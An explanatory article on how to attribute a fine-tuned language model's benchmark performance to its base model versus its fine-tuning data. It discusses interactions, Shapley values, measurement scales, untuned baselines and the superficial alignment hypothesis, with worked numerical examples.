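# Base model strength and training data in fine-tuned language models: how to separate their contributions

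## Base models, fine-tuning data and what it means to split the credit

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The resulting model's performance depends partly on the starting model and partly on the added examples. A developer can spend money on a stronger starting model or on more and better examples, and needs some way to separate the two contributions to choose sensibly. Researchers have several methods for this, all of which depend on a few definitions and on a decision about what "contribution" means.

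### From base model to tuned model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a model with instruction training replies that the capital is Paris.

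Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to get from one to the other. The training data are pairs of a prompt x and a response y, where y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) describes in words as the negative log-likelihood of the target tokens given the prompt. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the response in the dataset. Pretraining uses the same loss. In SFT, however, developers mask the prompt tokens, so the model gets practice at producing responses and none at predicting what users will ask. They also take smaller steps. For the open model OLMo 2, according to the RLHF Book, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

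Full-parameter tuning updates every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular alternative that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) writes the tuned matrix as W = W₀ + cBA, where c is a scaling constant, B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins at the base model. With m = n = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

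LoRA is cheaper than full-parameter tuning but performs slightly worse, at least on some tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews comparisons of the two and reports that many early findings of equal performance came from studies that chose their best checkpoint using the same data on which they reported results. In a stricter comparison, with separate data for model selection and 10 to 20 repeated runs, LoRA trailed full-parameter tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. That gap is small compared with most differences between base models, but it is as large as some of the disputed differences between datasets.

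### A score with several inputs

Developers compare tuned models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. P(b, d) is the score of base model b after fine-tuning on dataset d. Each tuned model then corresponds to one cell in a table whose rows are base models and whose columns are datasets.

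*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports results for four Qwen3 base models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD v2. On held-out questions, the tuned models scored 80.33, 84.20, 87.74 and 89.26 on F1, a measure of overlap between the given answer and the correct one. Because all four models were tuned on the same dataset, the 8.93-point gap between the smallest and the largest comes from the base, apart from luck in training. These four scores alone don't show how much SQuAD v2 contributed, because measuring that would also require each model's score before tuning.

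The notation P(b, d) also leaves out the tuning settings h, the prompt format f and the random seed s. A fuller version would be P(b, d, h, f, s).

The settings include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the choice between LoRA and full-parameter tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full-parameter tuning, especially to the learning rate. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore produce poor results that researchers wrongly blame on the dataset.

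Format matters because developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show who is speaking. A base model has not been trained on this template. The RLHF Book describes a small OLMo 2 model going through SFT. Before SFT, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. A few hundred steps later, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. This change will raise the model's score on a test that uses the template, even if the model has learned nothing else.

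The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of A in LoRA. Developers often train with several seeds and keep the best model. This is reasonable for a product but can skew a comparison, because the best of ten runs on one dataset will tend to beat a single run on another even when the datasets are equally good. From here on, P(b, d) means the average over seeds, with settings and format held fixed.

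### Main effects and interaction

The smallest table that can separate base from data has two bases and two datasets. Take an invented example:

| | Reference data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Reference base | 50% | 70% |
| Better base | 80% | 90.3% |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right raises the score by 40.3 points. How much of that is due to the base?

The better base adds 30 points with the reference data and 20.3 with the better data. Its main effect is the average of the two, 25.15 points. The better data adds 20 points to the reference base and 10.3 to the better base, for a main effect of 15.15 points.

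The two gains from the data differ by 9.7 points, and so do the two gains from the base. This is the interaction:

I = P(better, better) − P(better base, reference data) − P(reference base, better data) + P(reference, reference) = 90.3 − 80 − 70 + 50 = −9.7.

An interaction of zero would mean the better data adds the same number of points to either base. Here the interaction is negative, so each improvement adds less once the other is in place. A positive interaction would mean each improvement adds more when the other is in place, as when a dataset is useful only to a base strong enough to learn from it.

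Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. Each of the four scores carries sampling error, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and the interaction adds up all four errors. If the errors are independent, its standard error is exactly twice that of a main effect. With a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the interaction in the example would be about 2.7 points, small enough to detect −9.7. With 100 questions it would be about 8.4 points, and the interaction would be lost in the noise. (Asking all four models the same questions usually helps somewhat. Variation between seeds makes matters worse.)

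### Credit depends on the order

A common way to explain an improvement is to make one change at a time and record what each adds. If the base is changed first, it gets 30 points, which leaves 10.3 for the data. If the data is changed first, it gets 20 points, which leaves 20.3 for the base. Both accounts add up to 40.3. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with the same problem in financial forecasting, shows that in general every order gives an exact decomposition, and the order determines which factor receives the interaction. In this example, the interaction takes 9.7 points off the gain of whichever factor is changed last.

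An analyst can swap the base first or the data first on paper, and the fact that pretraining happens before fine-tuning is no reason to prefer either order. All four models in the table were pretrained and then fine-tuned, including the one with the better data on the reference base.

The standard solution is to average each factor's contribution over the possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which was developed in cooperative game theory to divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. It is (30 + 20.3) / 2 = 25.15 points for the base and (20 + 10.3) / 2 = 15.15 points for the data. With two factors at two values each, the Shapley values equal the main effects.

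Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, proves that two methods used by climate modellers both give the Shapley value, for any number of factors. One averages over orders, and the other divides each interaction equally among the factors that produce it. In the example, equal division gives the base 30 − 4.85 = 25.15 and the data 20 − 4.85 = 15.15, the same result as averaging over orders.

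The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the whole change, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, two factors with identical effects get equal credit, and when two scores are added together, each factor's credits for them are added too. Still, the even split is a convention. The base's credit is 25.15 points, but no two models in the table differ by that amount, and a developer who swaps the base will see a gain of 30 or 20.3 points, depending on the data already in use.

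The number of models required is the other limit. Calculating exact credits for ten ingredients of a training mix, each either included or left out, requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tuned models. Jansma shows how to estimate the credits from a random sample of orders. Twenty sampled orders of ten ingredients require at most 182 different models, but sampling adds error to the credits.

### The scale changes the answer

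Some negative interaction was almost inevitable because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for gains near the top. The two separate gains are 30 and 20 points, and 50 + 30 + 20 = 100, so the interaction could have been zero only with a perfect score. The interaction of −9.7 points therefore does not by itself show that the better base already contained some of what the better data had to offer.

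Statisticians often avoid the ceiling by using log-odds. If p is the proportion of correct answers, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. A score of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90.3% becomes 2.23. The gain from the better data then looks quite different, and it changes again if one counts the proportion of errors removed:

| Scale | Gain from better data, reference base | Gain from better data, better base |
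|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 10.3 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 51.5% |

The same four scores lead to different conclusions about which base the data helps more, depending on how the gain is measured. The data adds about half as many points to the better base as to the weaker one. The gain in log-odds is the same for both (the difference of 0.01 is rounding). But the data removes a larger share of the better base's errors.

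Loftus (1978) warned about this problem in *On interpretation of interactions*, using a made-up memory experiment to show that the same interaction in recall rates could persist, vanish or reverse in terms of the underlying memory, depending on how memory translates into correct answers. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the problem. They illustrate it with a 100 km trip, on which the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but only about 14 when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

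The right scale depends on the purpose. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company whose mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The programme works better on site if the company counts resignations prevented, and better remotely if it looks at relative risk or log-odds. They recommend choosing the scale that suits the decision and showing the results on more than one. The same reasoning applies to a tuned model. A firm whose staff must correct every wrong answer cares about the number of errors, so percentage points serve it well. The choice is harder for a researcher who wants to know whether two base models learned equally much from a dataset, because the score measures learning only indirectly. *Discourse on measurement* argues that if scores only put abilities in order,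 it is not meaningful to say that one ability changed faster than another.

Some interactions do survive a change of scale. Suppose the better data had raised the reference base from 50% to 70% but lowered the better base from 80% to 75%. No rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can turn that loss into a gain. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such crossover interactions nonremovable, and they most deserve a substantive explanation. Interactions that differ only in the size of the gain could come from the scale alone. Both kinds are plausible in large crossed experiments. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* that some base models gained from almost every dataset while others gained little, and that two datasets with similar effects on one base could have conflicting effects on another.

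### Why "what share comes from the base" is incomplete

On the Shapley split, the base in the example gets 25.15 of 40.3 points, or 62%. That percentage is meaningful only relative to the top left cell of the table.

The better base's share of the credit depends on the reference base it is compared with, even when the finished model is unchanged and still scores 90.3%. If a weaker reference base scores 20% with the reference data and 36.8% with the better data, switching to the better base adds 60 points with the reference data and 53.5 with the better data. Its Shapley credit is the average of the two, 56.75 points out of a total gain of 70.3, so its share rises from 62% with the original reference base to 81%.

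The reference dataset matters just as much. The reference can be a standard public dataset, a random sample from the same source, or no fine-tuning at all. If it is no fine-tuning, the data gets credit for everything SFT does, including teaching the model to stop at the end of its answer. If it is a decent public dataset, both columns of the table include that basic training, and the data gets credit only for its improvement over the public dataset. A buyer who can download the public dataset for free should insist on this second comparison, although a vendor of training data would prefer the first.

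A claim that "80% of the performance comes from the base model" has no definite meaning until its author names a reference base model, a reference dataset and a scale for measuring performance. If the base model and the data interact on that scale, the author also has to say how to divide the interaction between them.

### Three questions that people confuse

Even with all of that settled, "how much is due to the data?" can stand for quite different questions.

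One question is what explains the differences among a collection of models, such as the entries on a leaderboard. The usual tool is analysis of variance, which splits each score into an overall mean, a deviation due to the base, a deviation due to the data, an interaction and random error, and compares how much each part varies. With one model in each cell of the example, the base accounts for 71% of the variance, the data for 26% and the interaction for 3%. (The 71% differs from the earlier 62% because variance uses squares, which increase the larger effect's share.) These shares also depend on which models are in the collection. If 95% of the models on the leaderboard used the better base, with the two datasets still equally common on each base, every value in the table would stay the same, but the base's share would drop to 50% and the data's would rise to 48%, because most of the models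 would have the same base.

The geneticist Lewontin (2006) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first printed in 1974, that estimates of how far genes explain human traits are local, because they depend on which genes and environments are common in the population. When causes interact, it makes no sense to ask what share each contributed to a single individual's trait. If one man mixes mortar and another lays bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions to the wall by the volume of each material. Lewontin proposed studying the full table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment, which corresponds here to the table P(b, d).

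Egeland (2022), in *Heritability and Etiology*, replies that variance shares can still carry causal information, because a share above zero makes a causal relation more probable. That seems right, but its use here is limited. When experimenters assign the datasets to the bases themselves, nobody doubts that both have effects. The dispute is about the size of those effects, and Lewontin's point still applies to that. On a leaderboard, it can also be unclear whether an effect exists, since a skilled team may pick a strong base, build good data and choose better settings all at once.

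Credit can also be measured by what a particular model would lose without its better data or its better base. The model at 90.3% loses 10.3 points if the reference data replaces the better data, and 20.3 points if the reference base replaces the better base. These losses sum to 30.6 points, less than the total gain of 40.3, because each ingredient partly makes up for the absence of the other. When the interaction is positive, the losses sum to more than the total gain. This is common in epidemiology, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributable to several exposures can add up to more than 100%. If a test required both a strong base and the right examples, removing either would eliminate the whole gain, so each could be credited with all of it.

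A developer who may have to drop a dataset, say because of a licence dispute, needs to know how much performance would be lost without it. Shapley values do not measure this loss, though people sometimes use them as if they did. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a counterexample, the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃. When all three variables go from 0 to 1, the Shapley value credits each with 1. But setting X₂ back to 0 lowers the result by 2, and setting X₁ back lowers it by only 1. Other methods cover a narrower question, such as *TuCo* (2025), which uses the pretrained model to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to an individual response.

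The better data adds 20 points to the reference base's score. It may have taught the model a skill that the base lacked, or it may have elicited one, meaning that it brought out a skill the base already had. The four scores cannot show which happened, because either would produce the same numbers.

That takes a different kind of evidence, such as tests of the base model before fine-tuning or measurements of how scores change with the amount of data. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that models did best on tests of knowledge after only 240 examples. More data often made them worse, and with 1,920 examples the result depended heavily on how well the base model already knew the material. Since 240 examples can hold very little new knowledge, the early peak looks more like fine-tuning drawing out what the base already knew than teaching it new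 facts. The peak is weak evidence about larger datasets, though, because a model could be learning new facts from the additional examples while forgetting even more old ones.

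## Measuring what the base model can do before fine-tuning

The easiest way to estimate a dataset's contribution is to test the base model before and after fine-tuning and subtract the first score from the second. The estimate is P(b, d) − P(b, ∅), where ∅ means no fine-tuning. It is usually too high, because a base model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

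Besides the repetition and stray questions described earlier, an untuned model may give background instead of an answer, or answer in a way people find unhelpful, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. A grading program that looks for a number at the end of the response will mark most of these responses wrong.

Suppose a base model can solve 60% of the problems on a test, but only 30% of its responses are in a format that the grader accepts. If the two are independent, the model scores 18%. Fine-tuning raises the share of problems it can solve to 62% and the share of responses in an accepted format to 98%, so the score rises by 42.8 points to 60.8%. The base model would have scored 58.8% if 98% of its responses had been in an accepted format, so 40.8 points of the gain come from the training data's effect on formatting and 2 from its effect on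 problem solving.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Before tuning, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a network arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the base model already.

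In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. The base model got 8% of the direct questions right. After tuning on question-and-answer data that contained no information from after that date, it got 32%. The tuning data cannot have taught it the news, so presumably the tuned model made better guesses from what it already knew and put them in the expected form.

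It helps to split the gain in two. If P*(b) is the best score that a tester can get from the base model without tuning it for the task, then

P(b, d) − P(b, ∅) = [P*(b) − P(b, ∅)] + [P(b, d) − P*(b)].

The first bracket is the ability that the naive test missed. The second is an upper limit on what the data taught, because a better test might still find a higher P*(b). Researchers working on untuned baselines mostly try to raise P*(b) without cheating.

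### Better tests of an untuned model

The usual first step is few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question. The model picks up the expected form from them without any change to its weights. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) uses four examples by default because untuned models tend to do poorly without any. The examples are themselves a tiny dataset, but this is not a serious problem. Comparing the prompted model with one tuned on 10,000 examples still shows what the other 9,996 added, along with any benefit of training on examples instead of showing them.

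A base model's score still depends on the wording of the prompt and the method of marking. One way to handle this is to try several evaluation protocols and keep the highest score for each benchmark. The Chinese developers SII and Xinxu AI did this while pretraining their 801-30B-A3B model, as they report in *No Second Run* (2026). Their protocols differ in whether the model generates an answer or the tester compares the probabilities of given answers, how many examples the prompt contains, the required form of the final answer, and how the marker matches it.

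HumanEval results show why one protocol is not enough. On this benchmark, a model writes Python functions that must pass a set of tests. Under one protocol, the model sees three examples and then continues a bare function signature. Other protocols give it an instruction, with or without examples and with or without the signature. In the 801-30B-A3B run, the protocols produced different scores, and their ranking changed during pretraining. A developer who used only one protocol could have mistaken a change in how the model responded to prompts for a change in its programming ability.

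Taking the maximum of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average, which *No Second Run* doesn't discuss. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If their errors were independent, the highest score from five equally good protocols would be about 4 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because all five protocols use the same problems, so their errors aren't independent. A careful tester would choose the protocol on one half of the problems and report the score on the other half.

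The tuned model should also get the same choice of protocols, or the comparison favours the base model. Comparisons between base models should follow the same rule. The developers' table of seven base models reports the maximum score over protocols only for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, because that model followed instructions poorly. This did not change the ranking, since Gemma still came last.

Repeated sampling raises P*(b) further. Instead of one response per problem, the tester draws many and counts the problem as solved if any of them is correct. With n responses, c of them correct, the unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k tries is

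pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. If tuning raises accuracy on the first attempt but leaves pass@64 where it was, the likely explanation is that it made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

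Pass@k works for programming and for maths problems with unusual answers. It fails for multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing among four options succeeds at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. A high pass@64 also does little for a user who gets one answer and can't check it. For that user, a dataset that raises first-attempt accuracy from 5% to 90% accounts for nearly all of the model's usefulness, even if the model learned nothing new from it.

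### Training as a test

Some abilities may resist every prompt. Testers can then allow a little training, restricted so that it cannot teach much.

One test is to freeze the base model and train only its output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. The retrained model can use only information that the frozen layers already compute. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used this test to measure how much of the difference between a base model and its tuned version is superficial. Training the output layer was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but a persistent gap with the tuned version remained on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

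That gap could mean that the base model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability in a form that a single linear layer cannot extract. Vergara-Browne and colleagues favour the second explanation. They repeated the test on Olmo 3 7B and found that other ways of adapting the model were more compact and more accurate, and they see no reason to count only what a single linear layer can extract.

A different restriction applies to the data. The tester fine-tunes the whole model, but on examples that teach the form of an answer and little else. Raghavendra and colleagues did something close to this with Llama-3 8B. They tuned one copy on the 1,000 chat-style examples of *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, and other copies on 1,000 examples of the task that they meant to test:

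| Test | 1,000 chat examples | 1,000 task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| SubQA (questions that take several steps) | 21% | 36% |

On GSM8K, the task examples raised the score by 31.8 points more than the general chat examples did. Some of that difference comes from format rather than mathematics, because the task examples also taught a layout of sub-questions, a separator and a final answer, which the chat examples did not. A tighter control would use 100 examples of the same task, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors stop falling at about that number.

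Testers can also leave out the prompts and train on responses alone. This shows the model what good answers look like but doesn't train it to match answers to questions, so any skill at matching must come from pretraining. In a related result, Sun and Dredze's tuned models did about as well on test questions with a written instruction as on those in the training format. This agrees with a finding by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) that models still follow instructions after tuning on data that contains none.

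The last control removes the pretraining. A network with random weights goes through the same tuning, and its score measures what the data can do alone. For Olmo 3 7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a best GSM8K score of 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained ones. The data achieves almost nothing without the base, and the untuned base models also did badly. Most of the final score therefore comes from the positive interaction described earlier and can't be credited to the base or the data alone.

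Testing random weights also shows how well a model can score without pretraining. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, the best score from random weights was 26.6%, against 68.5% from pretrained ones. Some of these instructions, like avoiding commas, are presumably easy to obey while writing nonsense. A score of 30% on IFEval is therefore almost no evidence that an untuned model can follow instructions.

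Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, tested language models with every combination of pretraining and fine-tuning: neither, pretraining only, fine-tuning only, and both. Their design is a good template, but they wanted models of varied ability to compare with human test-takers, and they picked seven of 20 question categories based on how much scores rose after training. The gains in those seven categories will therefore be larger than in a typical one.

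### A three-way split of one task

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) combines several of these controls. The model's task is to work out who did what to whom. For example, given a sentence about a dog that took a walk in the park and the question of who took a walk, the model has to mark the words "the dog". The score is again F1.

They pretrained four small models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The sizes run from 0.4 to 56.7 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input. Each model then went through three conditions with the same training examples. In the first, the main layers kept random weights, and the experimenters trained only the embeddings and a small output layer that marks the answer. In the second, they did the same with the pretrained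 layers, again frozen. In the third, they tuned everything. The scores are averages over five seeds:

| | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers, frozen | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained, fully tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Added by pretraining | 12.1 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Added by full tuning | 8.2 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
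| Pretraining's share | 60% | 51% | 47% | 47% |

The share in the last row is

E = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random).

Pretraining adds more points with each increase in model size, rising from about 12 to 19. Its share falls only because full tuning's contribution grows faster, from about 8 to 21.

The design also lacks a condition in which a network starts from random weights and all of them are trained. Such a network might learn a good deal from these examples, but nobody knows how much, because the experimenters always kept the random layers frozen. The gains can therefore be split in only one order, with pretraining counted first, and this credits the whole interaction between pretraining and full tuning to full tuning. Some of the 21 points may reflect how well a pretrained network learns, and a fairer split would give pretraining part of the credit for those.

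A more serious problem is that many parameters in the "frozen" models were still trainable. Griffiths and Musolesi left the embeddings trainable because the input contains a token used as a separator, a role it did not have in pretraining. Embeddings make up about 90% of all parameters in the smallest model and close to 30% in the largest. They were also trainable in the random condition, but embeddings can adapt to useful layers in a way that they cannot adapt to useless ones.

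Griffiths and Musolesi checked this by freezing every embedding except the separator's. Pretraining's advantage over random layers shrank to 2.7 points in the 18.9M model and 3.6 points in the 56.7M model. In the two smaller models, it could not be distinguished from zero. For the largest model, pretraining's share is about 10% under this stricter control, compared with 47% under the looser one.

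The strict version is probably too strict, because one trainable token can convey only so much to a frozen network about its task, and simple probes of individual layers found some information about roles at all four sizes. Still, with the same model, data and score, pretraining gets 10% or 47% of the credit depending on how much the tester unfreezes. A claim that a frozen base model "already knows" something is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was left trainable.

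Such tiny models show that plain next-token prediction, on text without any question-and-answer format, gives a model usable information about who did what to whom. They also allow clean experiments, since experimenters can pretrain every model themselves and keep the corpus and vocabulary fixed. The percentages should not carry over to models with billions of parameters. The largest model here was trained on 1.8 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under a common rule of thumb, and its pretraining had not converged. The training data of commercial base models also includes a vast number of questions with answers, so those models start much closer to the task.

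### Does fine-tuning mostly teach style?

A good prompt recovers so much that fine-tuning may rarely teach anything else. LIMA (Zhou et al.) makes this claim and calls it the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for fine-tuning.

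"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples: 750 from web forums and how-to sites, 200 written by the researchers and 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also beat a model tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

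These results show that 1,000 examples can produce a decent assistant. They are weaker evidence of how much the base model and the training data each contributed, because the comparison did not include the untuned base model and most of the rival systems had different bases. The data did matter. In a side experiment on a 7B model, filtering the answers for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000.

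Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "Here". The words that conveyed facts were usually ones the base model would also have chosen.

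However, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already steered. At 92.2%, an answer of 100 tokens still contains about eight that the base model was unlikely to pick, and a few early tokens can determine whether the rest is a solution or a list of further questions. In a calculation, one different token can change the result.

Their second test avoids this problem, because the base model has to write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues used a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three fixed examples rewritten in the style of a polite assistant. When answers to 1,000 instructions were rated for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their tuned versions, including Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. For ordinary chat, P*(b) was therefore already as high as the tuned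 score, and the second bracket of the formula was around zero. This result is narrower than the hypothesis, because it covers two strong base models from 2023 and their developers' tuning.

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that chat is a poor test. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. They used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

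They also showed how misleading human-style preferences can be. On the GSM8K questions, GPT-4o preferred the chat-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24% of the time, although the chat-tuned model got 14.7% of the questions right and the maths-tuned model got 46.5%. LIMA's evidence came from preferences of this kind, which favour the same qualities that, under the hypothesis, fine-tuning teaches.

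The objection refutes the strong version of the claim, that a few examples are enough to bring a model to its peak performance, but it does not show that the extra examples taught new reasoning. The model may instead have become more reliable at a method it could already use some of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. Counting errors on first attempts cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but reporting pass@k for the base and tuned models would have helped.

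Part of the dispute comes from the word "superficial", which has no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose one. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model θ to a task T at a target score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

P is a program that can use the model's weights. Its length in bits includes everything it contains, such as a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight changes, but not the model's own weights. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough to get a pretrained model to a high score on many hard tasks. Nobody can calculate C exactly, so the experimenters search for short programs that reach a given score, and the length of the shortest one they find is an upper limit on C.

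The results support both sides, at different targets. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program about the size of one image file (151 kilobytes), a trivial amount next to the terabytes of pretraining data. Much longer programs barely improved on that, which suggests that going higher would take far more information. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, did not reach its plateau on GSM8K until the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, and nobody would call replacing every weight superficial. (A shorter program might exist that the search missed.)

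They also tested versions of the models that their developers had already post-trained, meaning fine-tuned and, usually, put through reinforcement learning. For these versions, program length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score was also higher, at 82.8% compared with 58.4% before post-training. The search over prompts, examples and weight changes had failed to produce this 24-point gain from the pretrained model, so the gain is some evidence that post-training taught the model something new. The evidence is not clean, because the post-training data included the GSM8K training set, and practice with that kind of question may explain part of the gain.

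The elicitation view still seems to be the majority view in 2026. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a dominant perspective and cites evidence that forcing new facts into a model during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes it hallucinate more. Critics have also moved closer to this view. In a summary of more than 2,000 tuning runs, Raghavendra writes that a small amount of SFT gives a model the style of step-by-step reasoning, and that further SFT is useful but brings small gains for the cost of the data. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills but says that eliciting old ones is far more efficient. It adds that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new to the model, since the skill may have appeared in its pretraining data.

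LIMA's conclusion seems about right for general assistants, where the first few hundred examples produce most of the improvement. It offers little reassurance to a developer who needs the last 20 points on a hard task.

### Gains that appear only after tuning

Every baseline so far relies on the assumption that a good enough test can detect, without real tuning, whatever the base model has gained from pretraining. Sun and Dredze gave an early reason to doubt this in 2024. They used 18 datasets and two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 1B. For OLMo, they also tested versions saved at intervals during pretraining, each before and after fine-tuning.

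Without fine-tuning, and with four examples in the prompt, OLMo improved on some datasets early in pretraining and then levelled off. On others, including MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), XSum (summaries) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), its score stayed flat throughout pretraining, and changing the number of examples in the prompt made no difference. Leaked test items do not explain the pattern, because the datasets that improved were absent from the pretraining data, while MNLI and XSum, which were more likely to have leaked, never improved.

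Fine-tuning helped most on the second group, where the base model had shown no ability. The ceiling on scores described earlier explains part of this. The finding also fits either account of fine-tuning, because a flat score could mean that the base model had learned nothing about the task or that it had learned something four examples could not bring out.

Fine-tuning the saved versions helps to tell these apart. Sun and Dredze found that further pretraining could improve a model in ways that showed only after fine-tuning. If two versions of OLMo have the same untuned score but the later one does better after the same tuning, the difference comes from pretraining, and testing only the untuned models would miss it. Subtracting the untuned score from the tuned score would then credit the fine-tuning data with the effect of the extra pretraining, in addition to the error about format.

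Early checkpoints also depended more on format. After fine-tuning, they did well only if the test questions had the same layout as the training examples, whereas later ones could follow a written instruction instead. Testing with a fixed prompt may therefore understate a weak base model's ability more than a strong one's, which would distort comparisons between them.

Fine-tuning can also hide abilities that the base model had. After tuning on classification tasks, the models scored on average 61.4% lower than before on tasks that require writing text. Tuning on writing tasks barely changed classification scores, although these were already close to chance. A tuned score minus an untuned one can therefore be too low as well as too high, depending on whether the test resembles the tuning data.

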